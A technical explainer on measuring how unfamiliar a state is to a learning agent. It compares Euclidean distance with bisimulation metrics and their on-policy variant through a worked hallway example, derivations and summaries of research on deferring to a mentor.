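# Judging whether a state is unfamiliar with bisimulation metrics and other task-relevant distances

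## What a novelty score is for, and why the distance decides it

A novelty score measures how unfamiliar a situation is to an agent that has learned from experience. Designers use it to decide when the agent may act on what it has learned and when it should stop, hand over control or ask for help. A simple and fairly old way to compute the score is to find the most similar situation on record and measure how far away it is. The result depends on how distance is defined. Appearance can be a poor guide, because situations that look alike can call for opposite actions and situations that look very different can call for the same one. Since 2004, when the first bisimulation metrics appeared, reinforcement learning researchers have worked on task-relevant distances, which depend on rewards and correct actions, on travel time, or on the parts of the world that the agent can control.

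### States, values and the log

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$ giving the expected immediate reward of action $a$ in state $s$, a transition function $P(s,a)$ giving the probabilities of the next states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less.

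A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The optimal value, $V^*(s)$, is the most that any policy can reach from $s$.

An agent that could break something expensive cannot learn by trying everything. It may instead learn from a log, a fixed set of recorded transitions that each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The log never covers everything. Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* that a learned value function can greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from the log, which results in a poor policy. This is one reason to measure how far the agent has strayed from its log.

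States are often camera images with thousands of pixels, which people rarely compare directly. Instead, a neural network called an encoder maps each state to a shorter vector, its embedding, and the designer measures distances between embeddings. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as an embedding in which distances reflect differences in rewards and transitions and don't depend on background or lighting.

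Given a distance $d$ and a log $D$, the novelty score of a state is its distance to the nearest logged state:

$$n(s) = \min_{s' \in D} d(s, s')$$

The agent defers or asks for help if $n(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Apart from the data, $n(s)$ depends only on $d$, so the choice of $d$ determines which states count as new. The same is true in neighbouring fields. For example, in *AIBL* (2026), a model of learning from stored instances, an observation has little support when its embedding is far from stored experience under the model's own similarity measure.

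### The rule and its guarantee

The rule goes back at least to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014). The agent in that paper keeps a memory of cases, each a state with the action it took there. In a new state, it finds the nearest case by Euclidean (straight-line) distance and repeats that case's action. If the nearest case lies beyond a threshold, the state counts as unknown and the agent has no action for it. The paper describes Euclidean distance as useful when one expects the value function to be continuous and smooth throughout the state space, a condition that later users have sometimes dropped.

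More recent theory replaces the blank with a mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor called safe in a similar situation is probably safe in this one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) builds a full algorithm on this assumption. At each step a default learner proposes an action, and the agent measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state in its memory where the mentor chose that action. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores the new case.

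Their formal condition shows what the distance has to deliver. Write $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy and $\mu(s,a)$ for the chance of avoiding an irreparable error when taking action $a$ in state $s$. Local generalization requires a constant $L$ such that, for all pairs of states,

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

The left side is the loss from using in $s$ what the mentor taught in $s'$, and the right side is a bound on that loss that shrinks with the distance. When the agent acts on a lesson from a state within $\varepsilon$, it therefore loses at most $L\varepsilon$. In total it falls short of the mentor by at most $L\varepsilon R$, where $R$ bounds how often the default learner mispredicts the mentor. A smaller threshold is safer, but the bound on the number of requests contains a term proportional to $1/\varepsilon^n$ for a state with $n$ dimensions,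 so with ten dimensions halving the threshold multiplies that term by 1,024. Plaut and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon$ shrinks suitably as the time horizon grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking falls to zero.

All of this requires a suitable distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as one plain number would put the two spots close together, and the condition might fail. A better encoding would put them farther apart. The agent need not know the encoding or $L$, only the distance to the nearest relevant case. But the proof assumes that distance is exact, and they concede that this is like requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector (a program that recognises inputs unlike its training data), which nobody has.

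### A hallway with four changes

A robot is in a hallway, with a single state in its log. It has two actions, the main path with a reward of 1 and the shortcut with a reward of 2. Each path leads to a different door, and behind both doors is an end state where the reward is always 0. The discount is 0.9. The robot has learned to take the shortcut, so the state is worth 2.

Suppose the robot meets four new states, each differing from the logged state in one way. In the first, the walls have been repainted. In the second, a vase stands on the shortcut, and the robot will break it without losing reward. In the third, a hole in the shortcut makes the shortcut worth −10. In the fourth, a forklift working beyond the doors reduces the robot's reward by 10 one step later, whichever path it takes. The robot describes a state by four features: wall colour, vase, hole and forklift. The logged state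 is (0, 0, 0, 0). Repainting changes the colour coordinate by 10, and each other change moves its own coordinate by 1. The threshold is 5.

| New state | Features | Euclidean distance | Worth of shortcut | Worth of main path | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Vase | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2, and a broken vase | 1 | no |
| Hole | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | −10 | 1 | no |
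| Forklift | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7 | 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 | no |

The repainted walls are a false alarm because the score flags the state as unfamiliar although the robot would have handled it well. The other three are missed hazards, dangerous unfamiliar states that the score marks as familiar. At the hole, the learned action is now wrong. At the forklift, the shortcut is still the better of two bad paths, but the robot should take neither and call someone. The vase is a side effect, a harm that the reward function leaves out, and it counts as a hazard here only because someone cares about the vase.

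Changing the threshold does not help, because a threshold only splits a ranking in two, and this ranking has the harmless state at the top. Any threshold from 1 up to just under 10 gives the same result. Below 1 the robot asks about all four states, and at 10 or above it asks about none.

Local generalization holds here for some constant $L$, but that does not rescue the rule. With rewards in place of survival chances, the hole alone forces $L$ to be at least 11, because the mentor would take the main path for 1, the lesson from the logged state leads to −10, and the two states are 1 apart. With $L = 11$, a threshold of 5 allows a loss of up to 55, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. Keeping the loss below 1 would require a threshold below 1/11, and the robot would then call for help whenever it saw a new coat of paint.

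Shrinking the colour coordinate fixes the problem, but it requires already knowing that colour is irrelevant and holes are not. That is easy with four labelled features, but with camera images or an embedding of 512 unlabelled numbers, working out which differences matter is most of the difficulty.

### What generic distances pick up in practice

The hallway is contrived, but experiments show the same errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, studied image classifiers whose users flag an input when its features lie far from the training features. Some features have nothing to do with the novelty at hand and blur the distance, much as wall colour does. When the researchers kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar from new images, detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions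 that worked for one set of new images did worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance. Other novelties leave no trace in the features at all. A network that had learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the distance score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. (AUROC is the probability that a random new input scores higher than a random familiar one.)

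This criticism needs some care when applied to agents. Li and colleagues want a detector to identify inputs that come from a different distribution. An agent's designer has the narrower goal of knowing whether what the agent learned still applies. The repainted walls in the hallway do come from a different distribution, so even a perfect detector of distribution shift would raise a false alarm there.

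Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, counted new environments as out of distribution only if the robot's expected cost in them was higher than in training. They tested a simulated drone among obstacles in a setting that was new but no harder, with an expected cost within 0.02 of the training figure. Two generic scores based on the confidence of the policy's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the task-driven detector flagged 0.1%. However, the task-driven detector compares costs the robot has already incurred with a bound on the expected cost, so it can detect a harmful change only after the robot has done badly, perhaps several times. The agent can, by contrast, compute a distance to the log before it moves.

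The evidence is mixed on whether measuring novelty in the agent's own embedding captures what matters to the task. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training and at random places in the test. The agent had learned to run right, and in the test it ran past the coin. An anomaly detector on the agent's embeddings did better than one on raw images, but neither clearly beat asking for help at random moments. The coin takes up very few pixels in a raw image, and it seems to be missing from the embedding altogether. To check this, the researchers trained a helper on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. With raw images as input, it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the agent's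 embeddings as input, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without. Running right had always led to the coin in training, so the network had no reason to represent the coin separately.

Later work on robots is more hopeful about embeddings. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) works in the policy's own embedding space because, the paper argues, anomalies there indicate failure better than unusual raw observations do. Generic scores are still used, however. *ANCHOR* (2026) trains small networks on the offline data to predict the output of a fixed random network, and uses their prediction error as the novelty score. It calls a state highly novel if its score is above the 95th percentile of scores on offline states, so about one offline state in twenty counts as highly novel. The paper uses the score to record where the agent goes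 and does not claim that novelty causes failure, which seems appropriately cautious.

A learned distance does not always do much better than a generic one, however. Dadashi and colleagues trained simulated robots from logs and rewarded them for staying near the logged data, once with a learned, task-based distance and once with plain Euclidean distance. The learned distance scored only slightly higher, averaging 48.0 against 47.0 for locomotion and 45.0 against 43.2 for hand manipulation, and the spread between runs was larger than either gap. They suggest that Euclidean distance already measures similarity well in some continuous control tasks, and they expect it to do badly on images. They also give the example of a maze, where two points on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but far apart on foot. So a generic distance may be good enough where outcomes change smoothly with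 the coordinates, which is the 2014 condition, but a hole in the floor changes them abruptly.

### The price of each error, and the steps of the work

A false alarm matters more when the penalty for getting help is larger. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each step in which an expert acts for it. The penalty is a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step, so at $\alpha = 1$ an agent that always hands over earns about zero. They compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over across 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all performed far below the best possible policy.

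For robots that run whole episodes, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) measures false alarms as the share of successful episodes in which the monitor fires, and also reports the share of failures it catches. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses the same false-alarm rate and also measures how early the alarm comes in failed episodes. These measures are convenient, but an episode in which the robot breaks the vase and still reaches the end state counts as a success, so an alarm about the vase counts as false.

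Anyone who wants a better score for the hallway must first state what closeness has to guarantee. The bisimulation metric, for example, guarantees that close states have similar values. They then choose a distance that gives the guarantee they need and train an encoder so that distances between embeddings approximate it. They turn the distance to the log into a score and set a threshold based on how much trouble asking causes and how much harm an accident would do. Finally, they check what the distance ignores and whether the encoder could have learned about the danger from the log. Any distance made only from rewards ignores the vase, and the robot's log contains no hole and no evidence that holes matter.

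## Making closeness guarantee similar value: the bisimulation metric

A better distance for the hallway must place the state with repainted walls close to the logged state and the state with the hole far from it, without anyone weighting the features by hand. The bisimulation metric does this by comparing what happens to an agent in two states and ignoring how the states look. If two states are close under this metric, the best value an agent could reach from one is close to the best value it could reach from the other. Computing the metric requires knowing or learning the rewards and transitions for both states.

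### From exact equivalence to a distance

Computer scientists who study concurrent processes call two states bisimilar if each can match every move of the other and the matching moves lead to states that are again bisimilar. Researchers used similar ideas to shrink models of decision problems. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that groups states and builds from the groups a smaller process that can be solved in place of the original. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) compared several notions of equivalence for Markov decision processes and judged bisimulation the most suitable.

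A bisimulation relation sorts states into classes. Two states $s$ and $s'$ may share a class only if, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(s,a)(C) = P(s',a)(C)$$

where $P(s,a)(C)$ is the probability that the next state falls in $C$. The agent may land in different states, as long as it lands in the same classes equally often. Several relations can meet this condition (putting every state in a class of its own always does), and bisimilarity is the one that lumps the most states together.

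To find it, one starts with all states in a single class and keeps splitting classes until nothing changes. In the hallway example, the hole's −10 is treated as an immediate reward, after which the robot reaches an ordinary door. The first split is by reward. The logged, repainted, vase and forklift hallways all have rewards of 1 and 2, so they stay together, while the hallway with the hole has rewards of 1 and −10 and splits off. The ordinary doors and the end state have a reward of 0 and form one class, and the doors with the forklift behind them have a reward of −10 and form another. Splitting by transitions then separates the forklift hallway, because it leads to the −10 doors and the other three lead to ordinary ones. No class splits after that, so the logged hallway ends up in the same class as the repainted and vase hallways.

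This sorting is what the robot needs, except for the vase, which doesn't affect any reward. But bisimulation requires an exact match. If the shortcut in some other hallway gives a reward of 1.99 where the logged one gives 2, that state is excluded from the class, just as the hole is. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point with two states that differ only in their chance of reaching a slightly rewarding third state. They are bisimilar only if those chances are exactly equal, and in practice the chances are usually estimates. A robot that asked for help whenever it left the logged classes would ask almost all the time.

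Ferns and colleagues therefore wanted a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and otherwise grows smoothly with the differences in rewards and probabilities. In the form now common, it is the distance that solves

$$d(s,s') = \max_{a} \Big( |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(s,a), P(s',a)\big) \Big)$$

The maximum picks the action for which the two states differ most, whether or not a sensible agent would take it. The first term inside is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares the distributions over next states using the Wasserstein distance $W_d$, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where moving from $u$ to $u'$ covers a distance of $d(u,u')$.

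Suppose that the forklift is behind the doors only 30% of the time, and that an ordinary door and a forklift door are 10 apart. The optimal transport plan leaves 0.7 of the probability in place and moves 0.3 a distance of 10, for a total of 3. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9 puts this hallway 2.7 from the logged one. A rarer or less harmful forklift would bring it closer.

The equation has only one solution, even though $d$ appears on both sides. We can find it by starting from any guess for $d$, putting it into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ for every pair of states, the transport plan that is optimal under one guess has an average distance at most $\delta$ larger under the other, because it moves one unit of probability in total. The two Wasserstein terms therefore differ by at most $\delta$. The discount reduces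 this to $\gamma\delta$, and the maximum over actions cannot increase it. Each round therefore shrinks the largest difference by at least the factor $\gamma$, which makes the update a contraction, so every starting guess converges to the same limit. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presents this result. It also presents the result that justifies the metric's name, that the pairs at distance zero form a bisimulation relation.

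### Working it out for the hallway

The calculation starts with all distances at zero. The table gives the distance of each new state from the logged one. Its last column gives the distance between a forklift door and an ordinary door.

| Round | Repainted walls | Vase | Hole | Forklift | Forklift door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
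| 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 10 |

In round 1 all next states are still at distance zero, so only immediate rewards count. At the hole, the main path gives the same reward as before, but the shortcut gives −10 instead of 2, so the maximum difference over the two actions is 12. The forklift hallway gives the same rewards as the logged one, so the distance between them is still zero. However, its doors are now at distance 10 from ordinary doors, and in round 2 this raises the hallway's distance to 9 after discounting. Round 3 changes no distances.

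Convergence is rarely this quick. Tao, Xu and You (2025) show in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* that after $n$ rounds starting from zero, the error is at most $\gamma^n \bar R/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar R$ is the largest difference in reward between two states under the same action. In the hallway $\bar R$ is 12, so this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only after 68 rounds. Two rounds are enough here only because nothing happens to the robot after its second step.

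Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, interpret the equation as a game, which makes the distances easier to understand. A challenger looks at two states and names an action meant to expose a difference between them. In the version that gives the ordinary metric, a matcher must play the same action in the other state but can choose how to pair the possible next states to keep the two futures alike. The challenger collects the difference in reward, and the game moves to the new pair. The distance is the discounted total the challenger collects when both play optimally. At the hole, the challenger names the shortcut and collects 12 immediately. With the forklift, it collects nothing at first and 10 a step later. The challenger never collects anything when comparing the repainted hallway with the logged one.

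With any threshold from 0 to just under 9, the robot now continues past the repainted walls and stops at the hole and the forklift. No threshold on Euclidean distance could do that.

### Why close states have similar best values

The guarantee is that for every pair of states

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le d(s,s')$$

The proof runs two calculations side by side. One is the calculation of $d$ above, with $d_0 = 0$ and $d_n$ for the distance after $n$ rounds. The other is value iteration, the standard way to compute the best value, which starts from $V_0 = 0$ and repeats

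$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P(s,a)}[V_n(u)] \Big)$$

until it settles at $V^*$. At round 0 both sides of the inequality are zero, so it holds. Now assume that $|V_n(u) - V_n(u')| \le d_n(u,u')$ for all pairs.

The difference between two maxima is never larger than the largest difference between their entries, which gives

$$|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(s')| \le \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, \big| \mathbb{E}[V_n(u)] - \mathbb{E}[V_n(u')] \big| \Big)$$

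with $u$ drawn from $P(s,a)$ and $u'$ from $P(s',a)$. Take any shipping plan between these two distributions. It pairs each $u$ with some $u'$, so the difference between the two averages is the average of $V_n(u) - V_n(u')$ over the pairs. By assumption that is at most the average of $d_n(u,u')$, which is the cost of the plan. Since this holds for every plan, it holds for the cheapest one, and the difference is at most $W_{d_n}(P(s,a), P(s',a))$. Putting this into the inequality turns the right-hand side into the definition of $d_{n+1}(s,s')$. So the claim passes from each round to the next, and letting $n$ grow gives the result for $V^*$ and $d$. Ferns and colleagues proved it by the same induction, with the Wasserstein distance written as a maximisation problem to which the (suitably scaled) values are one admissible solution.

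The argument uses only two properties of the distance. The distance takes the maximum over actions, which is needed because the best actions in $s$ and $s'$ may be different, and it gives the future a weight of at least $\gamma$.

### What the bound gives a novelty score

Let $\hat s$ be the logged state nearest to a new state $s$, so that the novelty score is $n(s) = d(s,\hat s)$. The agent does not know $V^*(\hat s)$. It has a learned estimate $\hat V(\hat s)$ with some error $e$. Adding the two gaps gives

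$$|V^*(s) - \hat V(\hat s)| \le n(s) + e$$

If the estimate is 2, the error at most 0.5 and the score 1, then the best value reachable from the new state lies between 0.5 and 3.5. For the forklift the score is 9, so the bound allows the value to have fallen from 2 to −7, which is what happened. A designer who knows the lowest acceptable value can use it to calculate a threshold for the score. The error $e$ matters only at the neighbour, but the score does not measure it, so a state can have a low score even when the value at its familiar neighbour was badly learned.

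This bound concerns the best that anyone could do from the new state. The robot, however, does what it learned at the neighbour, so one also needs to know how much that costs. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $a$ be the best action at $\hat s$. The reasoning of the proof, applied to this one action, shows that $Q^*(s,a)$ and $Q^*(\hat s,a)$ differ by at most $d(s,\hat s)$. Since $a$ is best at $\hat s$, $Q^*(\hat s,a)$ equals $V^*(\hat s)$, which in turn is within $d(s,\hat s)$ of $V^*(s)$. Therefore

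$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le 2\,d(s,\hat s)$$

Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used distances of this family to decide which actions to carry over from a small task to a large one, with a guarantee of this kind on the result. The hallway gives these figures:

| New state | Distance | Best value | Gap in best value | Loss from copying the shortcut | Bound on that loss |
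|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted walls | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0, in reward | 0 |
| Hole | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 24 |
| Forklift | 9 | −7 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

The bisimulation metric responds to the hole and the forklift because it bounds both the gap in best values and the loss from copying. The gap alone would make the hole look nearly familiar, because it is only 1 there, and the loss from copying alone would not reveal the forklift.

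The bound also gives the constant $L$ in Plaut and colleagues' local generalization condition. In the hallway, $L$ had to be at least 11 with Euclidean distance. With the bisimulation metric, and with value in place of survival chances, it is 2 in every problem, so the designer no longer has to guess it. If an optimal helper takes over whenever the score exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$, each copied action loses at most $2\varepsilon$ in value, and discounting limits the total loss over a run to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ that limit is 10, which is large for a hallway where the best outcome is 2. If the agent's action at $\hat s$ is worse than the best one there, that shortfall is added at every step.

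### When the new state belongs to another environment

The discussion so far assumes that the new state belongs to the same decision process as the log, which is often false. A robot that moves to a second building faces a new process, and its state there may have the same description as a logged one. For example, its camera may show only the hallway, while the second building has a forklift behind the doors and the first has none. A metric defined on one process must treat these two states as the same state and put them at distance 0.

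One earlier remedy was to merge the states of both buildings into one large process and compute the ordinary metric there. Tao and colleagues define the distance directly between a state $s$ of environment 1 and a state $s'$ of environment 2:

$$d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\, W\big(P_1(s,a), P_2(s',a);\, d^{1\text{-}2}\big) \Big)$$

The induction does not require both states to belong to the same process, so it still gives $|V_1^*(s) - V_2^*(s')| \le d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s')$. For the two hallways with the same camera image, the distance is 9, which equals the drop in value.

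Tao and colleagues also prove that the distance is the same in both directions and that it obeys a triangle inequality through a third environment. A designer who has a simulator of the second building can use this inequality to bound the distance from a logged state to the real new state. That distance is at most the distance from the logged state to the simulated state plus the distance from the simulated state to the real one. The designer can compute the first part in advance and estimate the second separately.

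Their bound covers a whole run in the new environment, with the agent acting in each state as it would in that state's counterpart in the old environment. Its loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance between counterparts, plus $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times its policy's shortfall from optimal in the old environment. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factors are 20 and 19. The bound therefore allows a policy that is 0.5 short of optimal in the old environment to be 9.5 short in the new one, even if every new state is at distance zero from its counterpart. Castro and Precup's earlier guarantee covered the effect of a single transferred action.

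The direct definition also needs less computation. With 1,000 states in the old environment and 10 in the new one, it compares 10,000 pairs of states, whereas the merged process has about a million. To test the bounds, Tao and colleagues generated random decision processes with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials at each of nine discount factors. Their bound held consistently, while an earlier similarity measure between environments failed to bound the loss. These problems are very small and have known rewards and transitions, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show that a robot could estimate the distance on arriving in an unfamiliar building.

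### Where the guarantee runs out

A small distance implies similar best values, but states that are far apart can also have similar best values. Suppose the hole is on the main path instead of the shortcut, so the main path gives a reward of −10. The distance from the logged state is 11, but the best value is still 2 because the robot takes the shortcut anyway. The score raises a false alarm because the maximum runs over all actions, including those the robot would never choose. Castro and Precup call this the metric's pessimism and propose variants that reduce it.

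One such relaxation is the lax bisimulation metric, from 2008, which lets an action in one state match a different action in the other. Zurek and colleagues note in their review that it never exceeds the ordinary metric. If a mirrored hallway gives a reward of 2 for the main path and 1 for the shortcut, its ordinary distance from the logged state is 1 and its lax distance is 0. The lax distance still bounds the difference in values, but it doesn't bound the loss from copying an action. A robot that repeats "shortcut" in the mirrored hallway loses 1 unit of reward even though the lax distance is 0. To avoid that loss, it would have to take the matching action instead of the one with the same name.

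Thresholds do not carry over between versions of the metric, because the weights on its two terms differ. The 2004 version puts a weight $c_R$ on the reward difference and $c_T$ on the Wasserstein term. Ferns and colleagues suggest $c_R = 1-\gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$, which keeps all distances between 0 and 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, give the general rule that $c_R\,|V^*(s)-V^*(s')| \le d(s,s')$ whenever $c_T \ge \gamma$. With $c_R = 0.1$, the hole is at 1.2 and the forklift at 0.9. A threshold of 1 then flags the hole but not the forklift, so the robot walks on towards the forklift. On the scale used above, the same threshold would have flagged both. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics*, set $c_T = c$ and $c_R = 1-c$. Two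 states within $\varepsilon$ of the same cluster centre can then differ in best value by almost $2\varepsilon/(1-c)$, which is $20\varepsilon$ at $c = 0.9$.

If $c_T$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the guarantee fails. For example, with $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.5$, the forklift would be at distance 5, but the value falls by 9.

Some tasks, such as reaching a goal or running a machine indefinitely, have no natural discount. At $\gamma = 1$ the contraction argument fails. For two states that each loop back to themselves with equal rewards, the equation reduces to $d = 0 + d$, which any number satisfies. Zurek and colleagues define the distance as the value of the game between challenger and matcher, which is unique even at $\gamma = 1$. This distance can be infinite, for instance when two states give different rewards forever. They show that it bounds differences in best total reward where those totals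 are finite. For tasks judged by average reward, it bounds differences in how good each state is as a starting point, provided that the best long-run average is the same from every state.

Computing the metric exactly is impractical for all but small problems. Each round requires a Wasserstein distance for every pair of states and every action, and *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) reports that each distance takes time roughly cubic in the number of states in practice. The work per round therefore grows with the fifth power of the number of states. With 1,000 states and two actions, one round takes on the order of $10^{15}$ operations. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006) had already identified the Wasserstein term as the computational bottleneck.

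In 2004, Ferns and colleagues tried a distance that takes less computation. It compares the probabilities of reaching each bisimilarity class and ignores how far apart the classes are. On a grid of 25 cells it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster, and the value bound still held. But at high discount factors it jumped from grouping no states to grouping all of them, so as a novelty score it would be close to the yes-or-no answer of the original relation. Kemertas and Jepson instead replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, an upper estimate that graphics processors compute quickly. Because the estimate is never too low, their guarantees still hold, but a robot using it would raise some extra false alarms.

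The need for data may be a worse problem. All these calculations need the transition probabilities, which an agent has to estimate from samples. By Tao and colleagues' formula, with 20 states, a discount of 0.9 and a largest reward difference of 1, getting every distance to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 600 million samples for each state and action. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer samples would surely suffice in practice, but it explains why nobody estimates the metric this way for a robot. The theory extends to continuous states, where Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2005) proved in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* that the best value still varies continuously with the distance. With camera images, though, designers have to train a network to approximate the metric, and the guarantee then holds only to the extent that the approximation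 is accurate.

The bound applies to the value of the best policy and can fail for other policies. Castro and colleagues construct two states and a policy for which the gap in value is $k$ times the distance, where $k$ is a parameter of their example. The bound can also fail for a robot in the repainted hallway. Suppose the robot avoids the shortcut and takes the main path because its network has never seen the new colour. It then earns 1 instead of 2, although the original and repainted hallways are at distance 0. The bound on optimal value still holds, since an optimal robot would earn 2 in both hallways, but this robot's own value has halved without triggering an alarm.

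## When the agent's own policy changes: on-policy bisimulation and MICo

A distance has to follow the agent's own policy to bound the value the agent actually gets, and not only the best value it could get. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) defines such a distance, the on-policy bisimulation metric.

The new metric drops the maximum over actions and averages over the actions that a policy $\pi$ chooses. Write $r^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, r(s,a)$ for the average reward in $s$, and $P^\pi(s)$ for the distribution of next states, averaged in the same way. The distance solves

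$$d^\pi(s,s') = |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(s')| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(s), P^\pi(s')\big)$$

and Castro proves, by the same kind of induction as for the original metric, that

$$|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s')| \le d^\pi(s,s')$$

For the robot that avoids the shortcut when the walls are repainted, the distance between the two hallways is now 1, which equals the amount the robot loses.

Some false alarms also disappear. The hallway with the hole in the main path is at distance 11 under the original metric but 0 for a robot that always takes the shortcut. Action names stop mattering too. In the mirrored hallway, where the main path gives 2 and the shortcut 1, a robot that takes the better path everywhere earns 2, as it does in the logged hallway, so the distance is again 0. This holds only if the robot runs its own policy in the new state, because a robot that copies the action from the nearest logged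 state follows a different policy.

### A hole at distance zero

The drawback is that the distance now depends on $\pi$, which keeps changing as the agent learns. The table compares distances from the logged hallway under three policies, each of which acts the same way in every hallway, with distances under the original metric.

| Basis of the distance | Repainted walls | Hole in the shortcut | Hole in the main path | Forklift |
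|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the main path | 0 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Each path half the time | 0 | 6 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Always the shortcut | 0 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Maximum over actions | 0 | 12 | 11 | 9 |

Suppose the robot starts out cautious and always takes the main path. The hallway with a hole in its shortcut is then correctly at distance 0 from the normal hallway, because the robot walks past the hole and gets its usual reward of 1. As training improves the policy, the robot starts taking the shortcut everywhere, even in the hallway with the hole, because the shortcut's reward is 2 in the log and the log has no examples of holes. The distance is now 12.

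Each number correctly bounds the value gap for its own policy, so a state judged familiar under the old policy may not be familiar under the new one. If a designer scored the hallway under the old policy and listed it as familiar, relying on that list now sends the robot into the hole.

The change can also be gradual. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its average reward is $1+p$ in the logged hallway and $1-11p$ in the one with the hole, so the distance is $12p$. Suppose each update moves the policy 1% of the way from its current form to always taking the shortcut. Each update then adds at most 0.12 to the distance, but the distance passes the robot's earlier threshold of 5 at the 54th update.

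### How far the metric can move

Kemertas and Jepson give a bound on this movement. It measures the change of policy by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. Total variation is 0 if the policies agree in a state and 1 if they never choose the same action there. Let $\delta$ be its largest value over all states. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with the weights used here, the bound is

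$$\max_{s,s'} |d^\pi(s,s') - d^{\pi'}(s,s')| \le \frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Switching policies changes the average reward in each of the two states by at most $\delta$, so the reward difference changes by at most $2\delta$. It also moves at most a share $\delta$ of the next-state probability in each state. No two states are more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ apart, so the discounted Wasserstein term changes by at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Together these changes are at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The distance appears on both sides of its own equation, which adds another factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the distance changes by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$.

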